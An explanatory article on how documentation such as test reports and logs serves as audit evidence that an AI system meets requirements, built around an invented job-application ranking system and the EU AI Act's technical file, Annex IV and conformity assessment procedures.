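# Documentation as evidence that an AI system meets its requirements

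## What has to be shown, by whom and to whom

The documentation of an AI system is the set of records its developers keep about it, including design documents, descriptions of the data, test reports, lists of known risks and logs of the system in use. Developers have long kept some of these for their own convenience, but lawmakers, customers and standards bodies now ask for them as proof. A company that sells software to sort job applications or read X-rays has to show outsiders that the software meets certain conditions, and most of the evidence it can offer is documents. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires this for systems it calls high-risk, which are those with uses on a list of sensitive ones that includes recruitment. The rules for recruitment systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).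 Lawmakers postponed the date earlier in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

A requirement is a condition that an AI system, or the company behind it, must meet. It may come from a law, a standard, a contract or the company's own policy. The company claims that the system meets the requirement and offers evidence, and somebody judges whether the evidence is good enough. It is easy to mistake a claim for evidence. "We tested the system for bias" is only a claim, and the evidence for it would be a test report showing which version the testers ran, on whose applications, on what date and with what results.

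### An invented example: ranking job applications

In this invented example, a company sells software that ranks job applications. The developers trained its model by running a program that adjusted the model's internal numbers until its scores fitted the outcomes of 80,000 past applications. When an employer enters new applications, the system scores each one for how well it suits the job, and the highest-scoring ones go on a shortlist for a recruiter to read.

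The first version shortlists 18% of the women who apply and 25% of the men, a ratio of 0.72. The company's own minimum is 0.80, so this version fails. If the men's rate stayed at 25%, the women's would have to rise to 20%. The 0.80 minimum is a requirement even though the company set it and the AI Act contains no such number.

Real products work in much the same way. In the typical sequence described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), software extracts the facts from a CV and a job description, turns both into lists of numbers, computes how closely they match, and ranks the applicants. A recruiter makes the final decision. Working with a bank's developers and compliance staff, Punzi and colleagues also broke the Act's main technical provisions down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions that a provider of such a system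 should be able to answer. One of the questions is which features of a candidate the developers assume to predict job performance. The report of an ablation test, in which the developers remove one attribute from the CVs and see how the scores change, would be suitable evidence.

### The parties

A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. Both definitions come from *Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built a ranking tool for its own use would be both. A company that pays a contractor to write the whole system and then sells it under its own brand is still the provider.

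A provider may depend on a supplier, for instance when it builds on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider is then responsible for the whole system but sees only part of the information about it. The employer relies on what the provider passes on. An applicant who wants to know why the system ranked her low will probably never see the provider's file.

An auditor examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal auditors, whom the provider employs, from external ones. Internal auditors can examine the training data and source code before release, while there is still time to change them, but outsiders put little trust in their findings, partly because companies rarely publish those findings. External auditors are more credible, but if they come only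 after release, a fault may harm people for some time before anyone corrects it.

External auditors include audit firms, researchers, campaigning organisations and state bodies. For example, the UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* presents a white paper and audit catalogue for machine learning models that the office wrote with the public auditors of Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany.

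Some external auditors have an official mandate. EU member states designate organisations called notified bodies to carry out conformity assessments, which establish whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Notified bodies do this only in certain cases. In the others, the provider assesses its own system, and the first outsider to read the documentation may be a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on the market. The regulator then has to reconstruct the provider's assessment, long after it was made, from whatever the provider wrote down.

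### Why so much rests on documents

Auditors of every kind tend to arrive after the developers have chosen and cleaned the data, trained several models and discarded most of them. Nobody can observe that work afterwards, and rerunning the training program would not recover the discussions in which people chose one setting over another.

The finished model is little help with this. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem for criminal investigators, who have to work out after the fact what somebody did with an AI system. Because developers largely try out different configurations and keep the one that performs best, an investigator can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether somebody gave it a certain property on purpose or the property emerged in training. The same limit applies to an auditor of the recruitment system. With access to the system and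 a suitable set of applications, the auditor could measure the ratio of 0.72 without the provider's documentation. But to find out whether anyone at the company noticed the figure, when they noticed it, and what they decided to do, the auditor needs records, meaning documents that people made at the time of an activity to show what they did or found.

Auditors test the product where they get access, but they still need its history because no test can be complete. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from Germany's federal office for information security and its partners, explains that the range of possible inputs is too large. A form with thirty yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion different sets of answers, and a free-text CV allows far more variation. Every test therefore covers only a sample, and to judge what a good result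 is worth, the auditor needs documents that show how the sample was chosen. A test also covers only the version being tested. If the provider changed the system in June, a test in September does not directly show how the system treated applicants in May.

Auditors therefore depend on people who may not have kept good records. Verma and colleagues write that developers in a fast-moving industry often see documenting data and testing as time-consuming and optional, and that missing logs are among the main obstacles to auditing AI. Documents that do exist may be out of date. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes teams that write their compliance reports separately from the code that trains the model, so an auditor who asks for proof gets evidence that is six months old.

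### Why ordinary software papers fall short

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, such as a database, a web page or a login. The methods software engineers have used for decades to document their work still suit those parts, but they are harder to apply to the model.

In a conventional program, a person writes the rule. If a recruitment program rejects everyone with less than two years' experience, a reviewer can find the line of code that does it and compare it with the specification. A machine learning model has no such line. The international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes the behaviour of these models as "not programmed" but "learned from the data". The training code of the invented system could be the same whether the 80,000 applications came from a hospital or a shipyard, but the two resulting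 models would rank people differently, so a reviewer who had only the code would miss most of what matters. *A comprehensive review of techniques for documenting artificial intelligence* (Königstorfer, 2024) therefore includes the training data and the steps of its preparation among the things AI documentation has to record, along with the choice of algorithm and settings and the developers' intended use for the system.

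The results are also statistical. One miscalculated salary is enough to prove that a payroll program has a bug. A ranking model will misjudge some applicants even when it works as well as its developers hoped, and the gap between 18% and 25% can be seen only across a group, so the size of the group matters. If the testers had used 100 women and 100 men, a difference of seven points or more would turn up by chance in more than one in five such tests, even if the system favoured neither. With 5,000 of each, it would practically never happen. A report that gives the two percentages is therefore close to useless if it leaves out the number of applicants.

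Performance can also shift after release even if nobody changes the code. An employer may start advertising on a different site and attract different kinds of applicants, which ISO/IEC calls data drift. Or the job may change, and with it the kind of applicant who suits it best, which is concept drift. Either way, a test report that was accurate at release may no longer describe the system in use. The standard's remedy is to keep measuring the system's inputs and outputs while it runs, which produces further records after a conventional project might have stopped keeping them.

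It is unclear how far developers have caught up with these differences. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It lists among those risks the inability to document AI work to the standard of traditional software "for all but the simplest of cases". NIST is revising the framework, but Königstorfer, who reviewed 38 papers on documentation methods in 2024, still found that the available guidelines fell short of what regulators and practitioners expect and that practitioners were unsure how to comply.

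### The lifecycle and the documents it leaves

Since an AI system depends on its data and keeps changing in use, its documents have to cover its whole lifecycle, from the first statement of purpose to retirement. *AI system lifecycle*, part of an Australian government standard, divides the lifecycle into three broad phases called discover, operate and retire, while ISO/IEC uses a longer sequence. The table below uses eight stages. Most of the documents listed come from the catalogue of Staeves and colleagues, who compared the steps in 20 lifecycle models and listed what each step produces. The last column applies them to the invented recruitment system.

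| Stage | Typical documents | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Problem statement, requirements, feasibility study, first risk assessment | The intended use (ranking applications for a recruiter) and the minimum ratio of 0.80 |
| Data | Purchase or access records, inspection notes, labelling instructions, preparation scripts | The origin of the 80,000 applications and the reasons for leaving any out |
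| Training | Model code, settings, performance measurements, saved intermediate versions | A log of each training run, including the models the developers rejected |
| Testing | Test plan, test results, audit findings | The report with 18%, 25% and 0.72, and the number of applicants behind them |
| Release | Approval, configuration files, instructions for use | The signature that lets a version go to employers, and guidance on reading a score |
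| Monitoring | Logs, user feedback, incident reports | Shortlisting rates for women and men, month by month |
| Change | Version history, reasons for the change, repeated tests | A comparison of the new version with the old one on the same applications |
| Retirement | Decision to withdraw, notices to deployers, record of what happened to the data | Confirmation that employers have stopped using the system, and the fate of the applicants' data |

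Developers don't always follow the order of the rows. They go back for more data after a bad test, or retrain a model that is already in use. Staeves and colleagues left their own stages unordered for this reason, and advise investigators to search all of them, regardless of which stage the suspected wrongdoing took place in. A change after release can also reopen earlier questions. Under the Act, such a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

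Some documents, such as minutes of board meetings and a written statement of how much risk the company will accept, belong to no single stage. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists both as evidence for auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models. Other documents may be held by organisations other than the provider, because the data, the model and the computers can each come from a different organisation with its own files.

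A small provider may have good reason to skip a process that makes sense for a large one. ISO/IEC allows this where the process is not relevant to the system, but to conform to the standard, the provider must justify and document the omission.

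## When a document counts as evidence

By the time an AI system reaches the market, its provider may have thousands of pages about it, most of them irrelevant to whether the system meets a given requirement. Auditors defined what counts as evidence long before AI, and their definitions work well for AI documentation too.

### The auditing profession's definitions

ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines audit evidence as "records, statements of fact or other information" that are relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. The audit criteria are the requirements that the auditor compares the evidence with. In the invented recruitment example, one criterion is the company's rule that the shortlisting rate for women must be at least 0.80 of the rate for men. The lease on the company's office is easy to verify but irrelevant to that rule. A developer's remark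 that the new version "seems a lot fairer" is relevant, but an auditor cannot verify it. A full test report is both relevant and verifiable.

Under this definition, the test report is evidence even if nobody has read it, provided that somebody could check it. Evidence can also count against the provider. For example, the report that gives the first version a ratio of 0.72 is good evidence that this version fails. ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation controls its work, but allows other uses if the auditors have the right competence. The current edition, from May 2026, has the same definition of audit evidence as the 2018 edition. According to ISO, its main changes concern remote auditing.

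International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500) requires auditors of company accounts to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" for their conclusions, according to *ISA (Ireland) 500*, a page by the Irish audit regulator IAASA. Sufficiency is the quantity of the evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on relevance and reliability. A commercial guide by Ciferi explains that auditors need more evidence where the risk of error is higher and may need less where the evidence is better.

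Evidence that is relevant to one point may be irrelevant to another. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, part of a manual from Kenya's accountancy institute, says that evidence that a company's inventory exists doesn't make up for missing evidence of its value. Similarly, a hundred pages on how the recruitment company protects applicants' data provide no evidence about the shortlisting ratio.

Reliability is how much an auditor can trust the information, and it depends on the source and the circumstances. ICPAK's manual ranks external evidence above internal evidence and documents above oral statements. It also treats a company's internal information as more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. These are rules of thumb, and a laboratory that the provider pays and that tests only the applications the provider sends may be less reliable than an internal log that the developers cannot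 edit.

To illustrate sufficiency, suppose the company retrains its model, and the report on the second version gives rates of 22% and 25%, a ratio of 0.88. If the testers used 5,000 women and 5,000 men, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the result, runs from 0.82 to 0.94, entirely above the minimum. With 200 of each, the interval runs from 0.62 to 1.25, so the same ratio of 0.88 is only weak evidence that the model meets the minimum.

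The file as a whole must also be sufficient, but nobody has a formula for judging this. Cameron, Franks and colleagues (2025) examined AI laws and frameworks from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Singapore in *Navigating accountability*. They found that the texts clearly describe activities that call for records, but that it can be difficult to identify which documents would together be enough.

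ISA 500 is under revision. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) published a draft in August and is taking comments until 15 December. Its work plan targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final text, so the existing standard remains in force for now. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a paper by the board's Australian counterpart, summarises the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate relevance and reliability, where they now only have to consider them. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability, and auditors would judge which of them matter for their purpose. XRB's *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), a consultation paper from New Zealand's standard-setter, lists possible drawbacks, including extra work for auditors and proportionately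 higher costs for small firms.

Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. This definition is stricter than ISO's because a provider cannot produce audit evidence alone and can only keep documents that will withstand an auditor's examination. ISO's wording is more useful to a provider deciding now what to keep.

### Information, disclosure, explanation and assertion

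A bare assertion is not evidence. Whether other information counts as evidence depends on the criterion. The fact that the model learned from 80,000 past applications is not evidence about the shortlisting ratio. But a purchase record for those applications is evidence that the provider meets a requirement to know where its training data came from.

Disclosure means giving information to somebody, whether or not that information is evidence. A company can publish 300 pages of assertions, or it can show an auditor excellent evidence in confidence and publish none of it. Verma and colleagues similarly distinguish transparency, the availability of information about a system, from auditability, the capacity of outsiders to evaluate the system against set standards.

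They also separate both from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. The recruitment software might show a recruiter that an applicant lost points for lacking a forklift licence. That explanation may be correct and useful, but ten thousand like it would not give the ratio between women and men unless somebody also counted the shortlists. An auditor could also establish the ratio for a model whose individual scores nobody can explain. Verma and colleagues accept that transparency and explanations make an audit easier, but argue that it can go ahead without either.

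### Why a record made at the time outranks a later summary

Suppose the system's true ratio is 0.75, so it fails, and the developers test it on 200 women and 200 men. The result will be 0.80 or higher by chance about 37% of the time. If they run six such tests on different applicants, the probability that at least one reaches 0.80 is about 94%. Someone who later writes a summary for an auditor can describe only that test without saying anything false. If the testing program logs every run as it happens, the log will show all six.

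The summary's writer knows which result the company needs, whereas the log's entries were made before anyone knew which ones would matter. People also forget, and a summary cannot be more reliable than the records and memories behind it. Cameron and colleagues recommend that archivists look for evidence in what they call paradata, the information that an AI system and the people who build it produce about a process while it is under way.

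A record made at the time of a test can still be wrong. If the testing program has a bug, it will log the wrong figure every time, and a later analysis that finds the bug is better evidence than the log. An auditor facing 40,000 log entries also needs a summary to find the relevant ones. It is sensible to keep both the log and the summary, with each figure in the summary linked to the entries behind it.

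### From the file to the system

A test report is a fact about the provider's file. To draw a conclusion about the system from it, an auditor has to rely on four premises:

1. Somebody did the work that the record describes.
2. They recorded it truthfully.
3. The record concerns the version of the system in question.
4. The recorded result bears on the requirement.

A document may describe work that never took place. An employee may have copied the report from an earlier product and changed the date, or a manager may have signed the approval form for a review that nobody held. Even without any dishonesty, a hurried reader can mistake a detailed test plan for a report of a test.

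A record can be false by accident. If the script that computes the rates counts every applicant who left the question about sex blank as a man, both the men's rate and the ratio may be wrong. Deliberate changes are harder to catch. According to AUASB, the proposed ISA 500 would require auditors to obtain evidence about the reliability of information, for example by testing the controls that protect it. They would not have to consider the authenticity of every record. But the IAASB proposes to delete from a related standard the wording about accepting records and documents as genuine.

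An accurate report can easily describe the wrong version of a system, especially an AI system. The company may retrain the model in June and keep the product's name. A supplier may update the language model that extracts facts from CVs. An employer may double the length of the shortlist, which can change the ratio even though every score stays the same. To tie a report to a version, developers can record a hash, a short code that a program computes from the model file and that practically always changes if the file does. The supplier's update and the employer's new setting wouldn't change the hash, so the report also has to identify the version of the supplier's model and the length of the shortlist.

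Finally, the result may have little to do with the requirement. The testers may have measured how often recruiters agreed with the ranking, even though the requirement concerns women's and men's chances. Or they may have used applications for office jobs, although the employer is hiring for a warehouse. The auditor can't judge this from dates and hashes alone and has to understand what the requirement is for and how employers use the system.

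Small doubts about the premises add up. If an auditor gives each of the four premises a 90% probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. This is how likely the report is to support a conclusion about the system. The probability that the system complies may be different, because a system can meet the requirement even if the report on it is worthless.

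### How far a document should change an auditor's mind

Probability theory gives a way to compare documents. The odds of compliance are the probability that the system meets the requirement divided by the probability that it does not. Bayes' rule then states:

odds after seeing the document = odds before × (probability of the document if the system complies ÷ probability of the document if it does not)

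The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If compliant and non-compliant providers are equally likely to have the document, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

The following figures are made up for illustration. Out of 100 providers, 60 have a system that meets the requirement, so before seeing any document the auditor puts the probability at 60%, which is odds of 1.5. A written policy on fair recruitment exists at 95% of the compliant providers and 70% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or 1.36, and the odds rise to 2.04, a probability of about 67%. A test log detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the test, with a passing result, exists at 90% of the compliant providers and 10% of the others. Its ratio is 9, the odds rise to 13.5, and the probability is about 93%. The same results come from counting providers:

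| What the auditor finds | Compliant providers (of 60) | Non-compliant providers (of 40) | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy text | 57 | 28 | 67% |
| A repeatable test log | 54 | 4 | 93% |
| No policy text | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| No repeatable test log | 6 | 36 | 14% |

The policy is weak evidence because it is easy to write, whatever state the system is in. A language model can now draft one in a minute. For any document, an auditor can therefore ask how likely it is that a provider with a failing system would also have it.

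By the same arithmetic, it would take eight independent documents as weak as the policy to outweigh the one test log. In practice, such documents are rarely independent. If the same person wrote the policy, the training slides and the ethics statement in the same week, the slides and the statement add almost no evidence beyond the policy.

The four non-compliant providers with a passing log have one either because a premise failed or because the sample happened to make the system look better than it is. An auditor can rule out some of these cases by checking the logs. If the auditor repeats each test, and all 54 logs from compliant providers hold up but only one of the other four does, then a provider whose log holds up has a 54 in 55 chance of being compliant, or about 98%.

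The judgement is still subjective, because nobody has measured the percentages for real providers and the result depends on the auditor's starting estimate. An auditor who began at 30% would reach only 79% after seeing the log. The two auditors can still agree that the log is much stronger evidence than the policy, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on where they started.

### Missing records, useless tests and readable files

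Developers sometimes do the work but keep no record of it, or lose the record. In the table, a missing log lowers the probability of compliance from 60% to 14%, but the drop is this large only because nine out of ten compliant providers have a log. In an industry with worse record-keeping, a missing log is weaker evidence of non-compliance. If only 30% of compliant providers and 5% of the others had logs, 42 compliant and 38 non-compliant providers would lack one, and the probability of compliance would be just over half.

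The auditor can look for other evidence. A developer who ran the test can describe it, and ISO's definition of evidence includes statements of fact, although ICPAK's manual ranks oral evidence below documents. Someone can also rerun the test, but the result is evidence only about the system today, not about whether anyone tested it before release. If the requirement is to keep the record, the provider has not met it, however well the system performs.

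Conversely, an accurate record can describe a useless test. Suppose the recruitment company's testers check that the right version of the model never receives an applicant's name or sex, and document the check perfectly. The model can still favour men through details that differ between the sexes on average, such as career breaks. The first version, with its ratio of 0.72, might have passed the same check. If failing systems pass as often as good ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the auditor should stay at 60%. The record is instead evidence that the model doesn't use an applicant's name or sex directly.

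A file may also be complete enough for an outsider to understand the whole model from it. For fifteen years, American bank supervisors asked for this. In April 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2011), and the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, their guidance on the models that banks use. The agencies wrote that documentation should be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. They advised banks to give developers incentives to write it, since people who know a model well may not see the point. The Society of Actuaries (2016) noted that insurers outside the guidance's scope also took an interest in it.

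The supervisors replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has a two-sentence section on documentation and drops the criterion about outsiders. Under the 2011 text, risk management "will be ineffective" without adequate documentation, but the new text describes documentation as helpful. Banks should still document a model's design when they validate it, but supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if a bank's poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning but not generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a request for information on how banks use these.

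Even under the 2011 criterion, a readable file did not prove that a model was good. A clear and complete file on the first version of the recruitment system, for example, would let any outsider see that the system fails. But such a file makes the rest of the evidence verifiable, because an auditor who understands the model knows which tests matter and can tell if one is missing. It is also harder to invent, because the number of applicants in the data description has to match the number in the test report, and the dates have to fit the training log. A provider that expects an outside auditor therefore still has good reason to meet the 2011 criterion, even though US bank supervisors have dropped it.

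## The technical file required by the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act goes into more detail than any other law that requires companies to document AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. This file has to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities and notified bodies "the necessary information in a clear and comprehensive form" to assess the system themselves. Accurate records would not be enough if an outsider couldn't tell from them whether the system complies.

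The duty does not apply yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed it.

### The requirements behind the file

The file has to cover the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them with the recent changes marked. Article 8 is a general duty to comply, and the others deal with particular subjects:

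- Article 9 requires a risk management system. Throughout the lifecycle, the provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Article 10 concerns data. The provider has to know the origin of the data, examine it for biases, and use data sets that are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- Article 11 is the duty to keep the file itself, and Article 12 requires automatic logs.
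- Article 13 requires instructions that allow a deployer to interpret the system's output and use it properly.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee, which includes being able to override the system or stop it.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness (resilience to errors and faults) and cybersecurity.

None of these articles sets a minimum score. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. The recruitment company therefore has to choose its own figure, such as 0.80, before it tests, and its file should justify that figure as well as report the result.

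### Annex IV, item by item

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the file's minimum contents in nine points. For some items, it names the relevant requirement, such as Article 9 for risk management and Article 14 for human oversight. The other matches in the third column below are based on the subject matter.

| Item | What the file must contain | Requirement it supports | In the recruitment example |
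|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description: intended purpose, provider, version, connected hardware and software, user interface, instructions for use | Article 13 directly, and the rest because the intended purpose determines what they demand | Ranking applications for a recruiter; version 2, a retrained version 1 |
| 2(a) | Development steps, including any pre-trained systems or outside tools | Articles 10 and 15 | The supplier's language model that extracts facts from CVs |
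| 2(b) | Design: general logic, main choices, reasons, assumptions, trade-offs | Articles 9 and 10 | The assumption that past outcomes show who suits a job |
| 2(c) | Architecture and computing resources | Article 15 | How extraction, scoring and ranking fit together |
| 2(d) | Data: origin, scope, selection, labelling, cleaning | Article 10 | The source of the 80,000 applications |
| 2(e) | Assessment of the human oversight needed | Articles 13 and 14 | What a recruiter must see in order to question a score |
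| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | Articles 13 and 15 | Retraining every June on the past year's applications |
| 2(g) | Testing: data, metrics, possible discrimination, test logs, signed and dated reports | Articles 9, 10 and 15 | The report with 22%, 25% and 0.88 |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Article 15 | A defence against hidden text in CVs that raises the score |
| 3 | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, oversight measures, input data | Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15 | A warning that scores are less accurate for people changing careers |
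| 4 | Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Articles 9 and 15 | Why the company compares shortlisting rates |
| 5 | The risk management system | Article 9 | An entry on the risk of favouring men, with the measures taken |
| 6 | Changes over the lifecycle | Articles 9 and 15 | What changed between versions 1 and 2 |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, the provider's own solutions | Articles 8 to 15 | A description of how the company meets each article |
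| 8 | A copy of the declaration of conformity | Articles 8 to 15, as a formal claim | The signed declaration |
| 9 | The system for evaluating performance after release, with a monitoring plan | Article 9, which draws on the monitoring data | Monthly shortlisting rates for women and men |

Item 2(b) covers information that an auditor could hardly get from the finished system. The recruitment model learned from the outcomes of past applications, on the assumption that they show who was suited to the job. If past recruiters preferred men, the model may have learned the same preference, which would improve its results on a test that compares its scores with their decisions. An auditor who reads the assumption in the file knows to ask how those decisions were made.

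For item 2(a), the provider depends on its supplier, which may be reluctant to explain how it trained the language model. Article 25 of the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Item 2(g) requires "all test reports", so a provider cannot file only the best of several results. But the annex does not define "test", and a developer who tries the model on a few hundred applications one afternoon might not think of that as a test that needs a signed report.

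Item 7 requires a provider to list the harmonised standards it follows or, if it follows none, to describe its own solution in detail. Following a harmonised standard also creates a presumption that the system meets the matching requirement.

The annex requires a "general description" in one place and a "detailed description" in another, but it does not prescribe a length or layout. Two companies could therefore submit files of very different sizes for similar products. Several organisations have written templates to provide the missing guidance.

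### Logs, retention and access

Annex IV has no item on the logs that a system produces in use, although the file must cover the logging requirement in Article 12. The file addresses logging indirectly through the instructions for use, which must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. Because Annex IV sets only the file's minimum contents, the provider would do well to also describe the logging itself.

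The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists minimum contents for the logs, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, so the recruitment company has to work out for itself which events matter. To follow its ratio month by month, it would need to record at least the model version, each score and whether the applicant was shortlisted, and it would need a lawful way of knowing which applicants were women.

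Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical file available to the authorities for ten years after release, along with the quality management system documents, any decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A regulator who investigates in the eighth year can therefore read the original test report but may find no logs from the early years. Article 18 does not mention the training data or the trained model, so a provider that wants an outsider to be able to repeat its tests will have to keep both even though the article does not require it, where data protection law allows.

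Privacy rules can make it impossible to repeat a bias test. Under the new Article 4a, providers may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the applicants, but afterwards nobody can rerun the test on the same data. The test report should therefore include the number of people in each group and the full calculation.

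Market surveillance authorities have a right to full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. They can access the source code only if they give reasons, the code is necessary for assessing the system, and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A regulator will therefore normally read the file before it sees any code, so a misleading file could misdirect the investigation.

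National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. None of these articles gives a rejected applicant access to the file.

In the declaration of conformity, the provider formally states that the system meets the requirements and takes responsibility for its compliance. The declaration is weak evidence about the system, because every provider must have one before selling a high-risk system. Its main use is that the provider cannot later deny having made the claim.

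### Who checks the file before release

A conformity assessment has to take place before a high-risk system goes on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* determines who carries it out:

| System | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider chooses between Annex VI and Annex VII | Optional |
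| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | Required |
| The other listed uses, including recruitment, education and credit scoring | Annex VI | None |
| AI in products such as medical devices | The procedure in the law on that product, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on the product law |

If a system falls under both a product law and the list of uses, the provider follows the product law. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

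The procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, known as internal control, consists of three checks by the provider:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical file to assess whether the system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its monitoring after release, are consistent with the file.

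In the second check, the provider examines documents. Annex VI does not require the provider to repeat any test or to assign the check to someone who was not involved in development. The third check offers some protection against a file that describes work nobody did, but only if the person doing it looks beyond the file.

In the recruitment example, the company's compliance officer might spend two weeks on these checks. The company then signs the declaration, adds the CE marking to indicate that the system complies with EU law, registers the system in an EU database and starts selling it. Nobody outside the company needs to have read the file by then, and nobody will unless an authority requests it.

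Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VII*, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice, which assesses the quality management system and examines the technical file. The notified body gets full access to the training and test data where necessary, and can demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. It then issues a certificate or refuses one, giving detailed reasons. If the training data was the problem, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

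A substantial modification requires a new assessment under either procedure. The German technical association VDE notes an exception for changes the provider determined and documented in advance, which is the purpose of item 2(f) in Annex IV. If the recruitment company's file describes the June retraining and how far results may change, the company can retrain without repeating the assessment. This gives providers an incentive to describe planned changes broadly, so an auditor should check that the description is specific enough to exclude some changes.

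### The case for and against self-assessment

The provider knows its system better than anyone else and can start checking it while the design is still easy to change. An outside review costs money and takes time, especially if too few reviewers are qualified. The lawmakers explained in the recitals of the 2024 Act that professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but many of the listed uses involve different risks, such as discrimination. They therefore limited outside review "at least in an initial phase". According to VDE, the Commission can later extend outside review to other critical areas for providers that do not apply harmonised standards or common specifications.

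An authority can still demand the file from a self-assessing provider at any time during the ten years. Breaches of the provider's obligations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small and mid-sized ones.

The provider wants to sell the system, and this can affect the result even if it does not lie, because the requirements leave so much to its judgement. If the recruitment company had set its minimum ratio at 0.70 instead of 0.80, the first version, with a ratio of 0.72, would have passed, and every document in the file could still have been accurate. A notified body could ask why 0.70 is appropriate and refuse the certificate if the answer is poor. Under internal control, the people who chose the threshold may also judge whether it was appropriate.

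A provider may itself decide that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the rules. It then has to document this conclusion and register the system, but it doesn't have to produce the technical file. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the recruitment company couldn't use it.

How well fines deter providers depends on how often authorities inspect. In a hypothetical case, correcting a biased model costs €200,000, and a provider caught selling it uncorrected would be fined €3 million. If an authority examines one provider in fifty, the expected fine is €60,000, and a company that cares only about money will leave the model as it is. If it examines one in ten, the expected fine is €300,000, and correcting the model is cheaper. Lost customers and lawsuits would add to the cost of being caught. Nobody knows how often authorities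 will inspect, since the obligations do not yet apply.

Outside review also has weaknesses. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, and the review starts from the file the provider wrote. Still, the notified body's right to demand new tests is an advantage, and for a system that decides who gets a job interview, the argument for at least one independent reader before release seems stronger than the lawmakers' arguments against it. The practical difficulty is finding enough competent readers. As a middle option, the provider could voluntarily hire an external auditor, which Annex VI allows but offers no incentive to do.

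### What changed in 2026

The amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Reports give different adoption dates, probably because they refer to different steps. A footnote in the signed version, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives 16 June 2026 for Parliament's position and 29 June for the Council's decision. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

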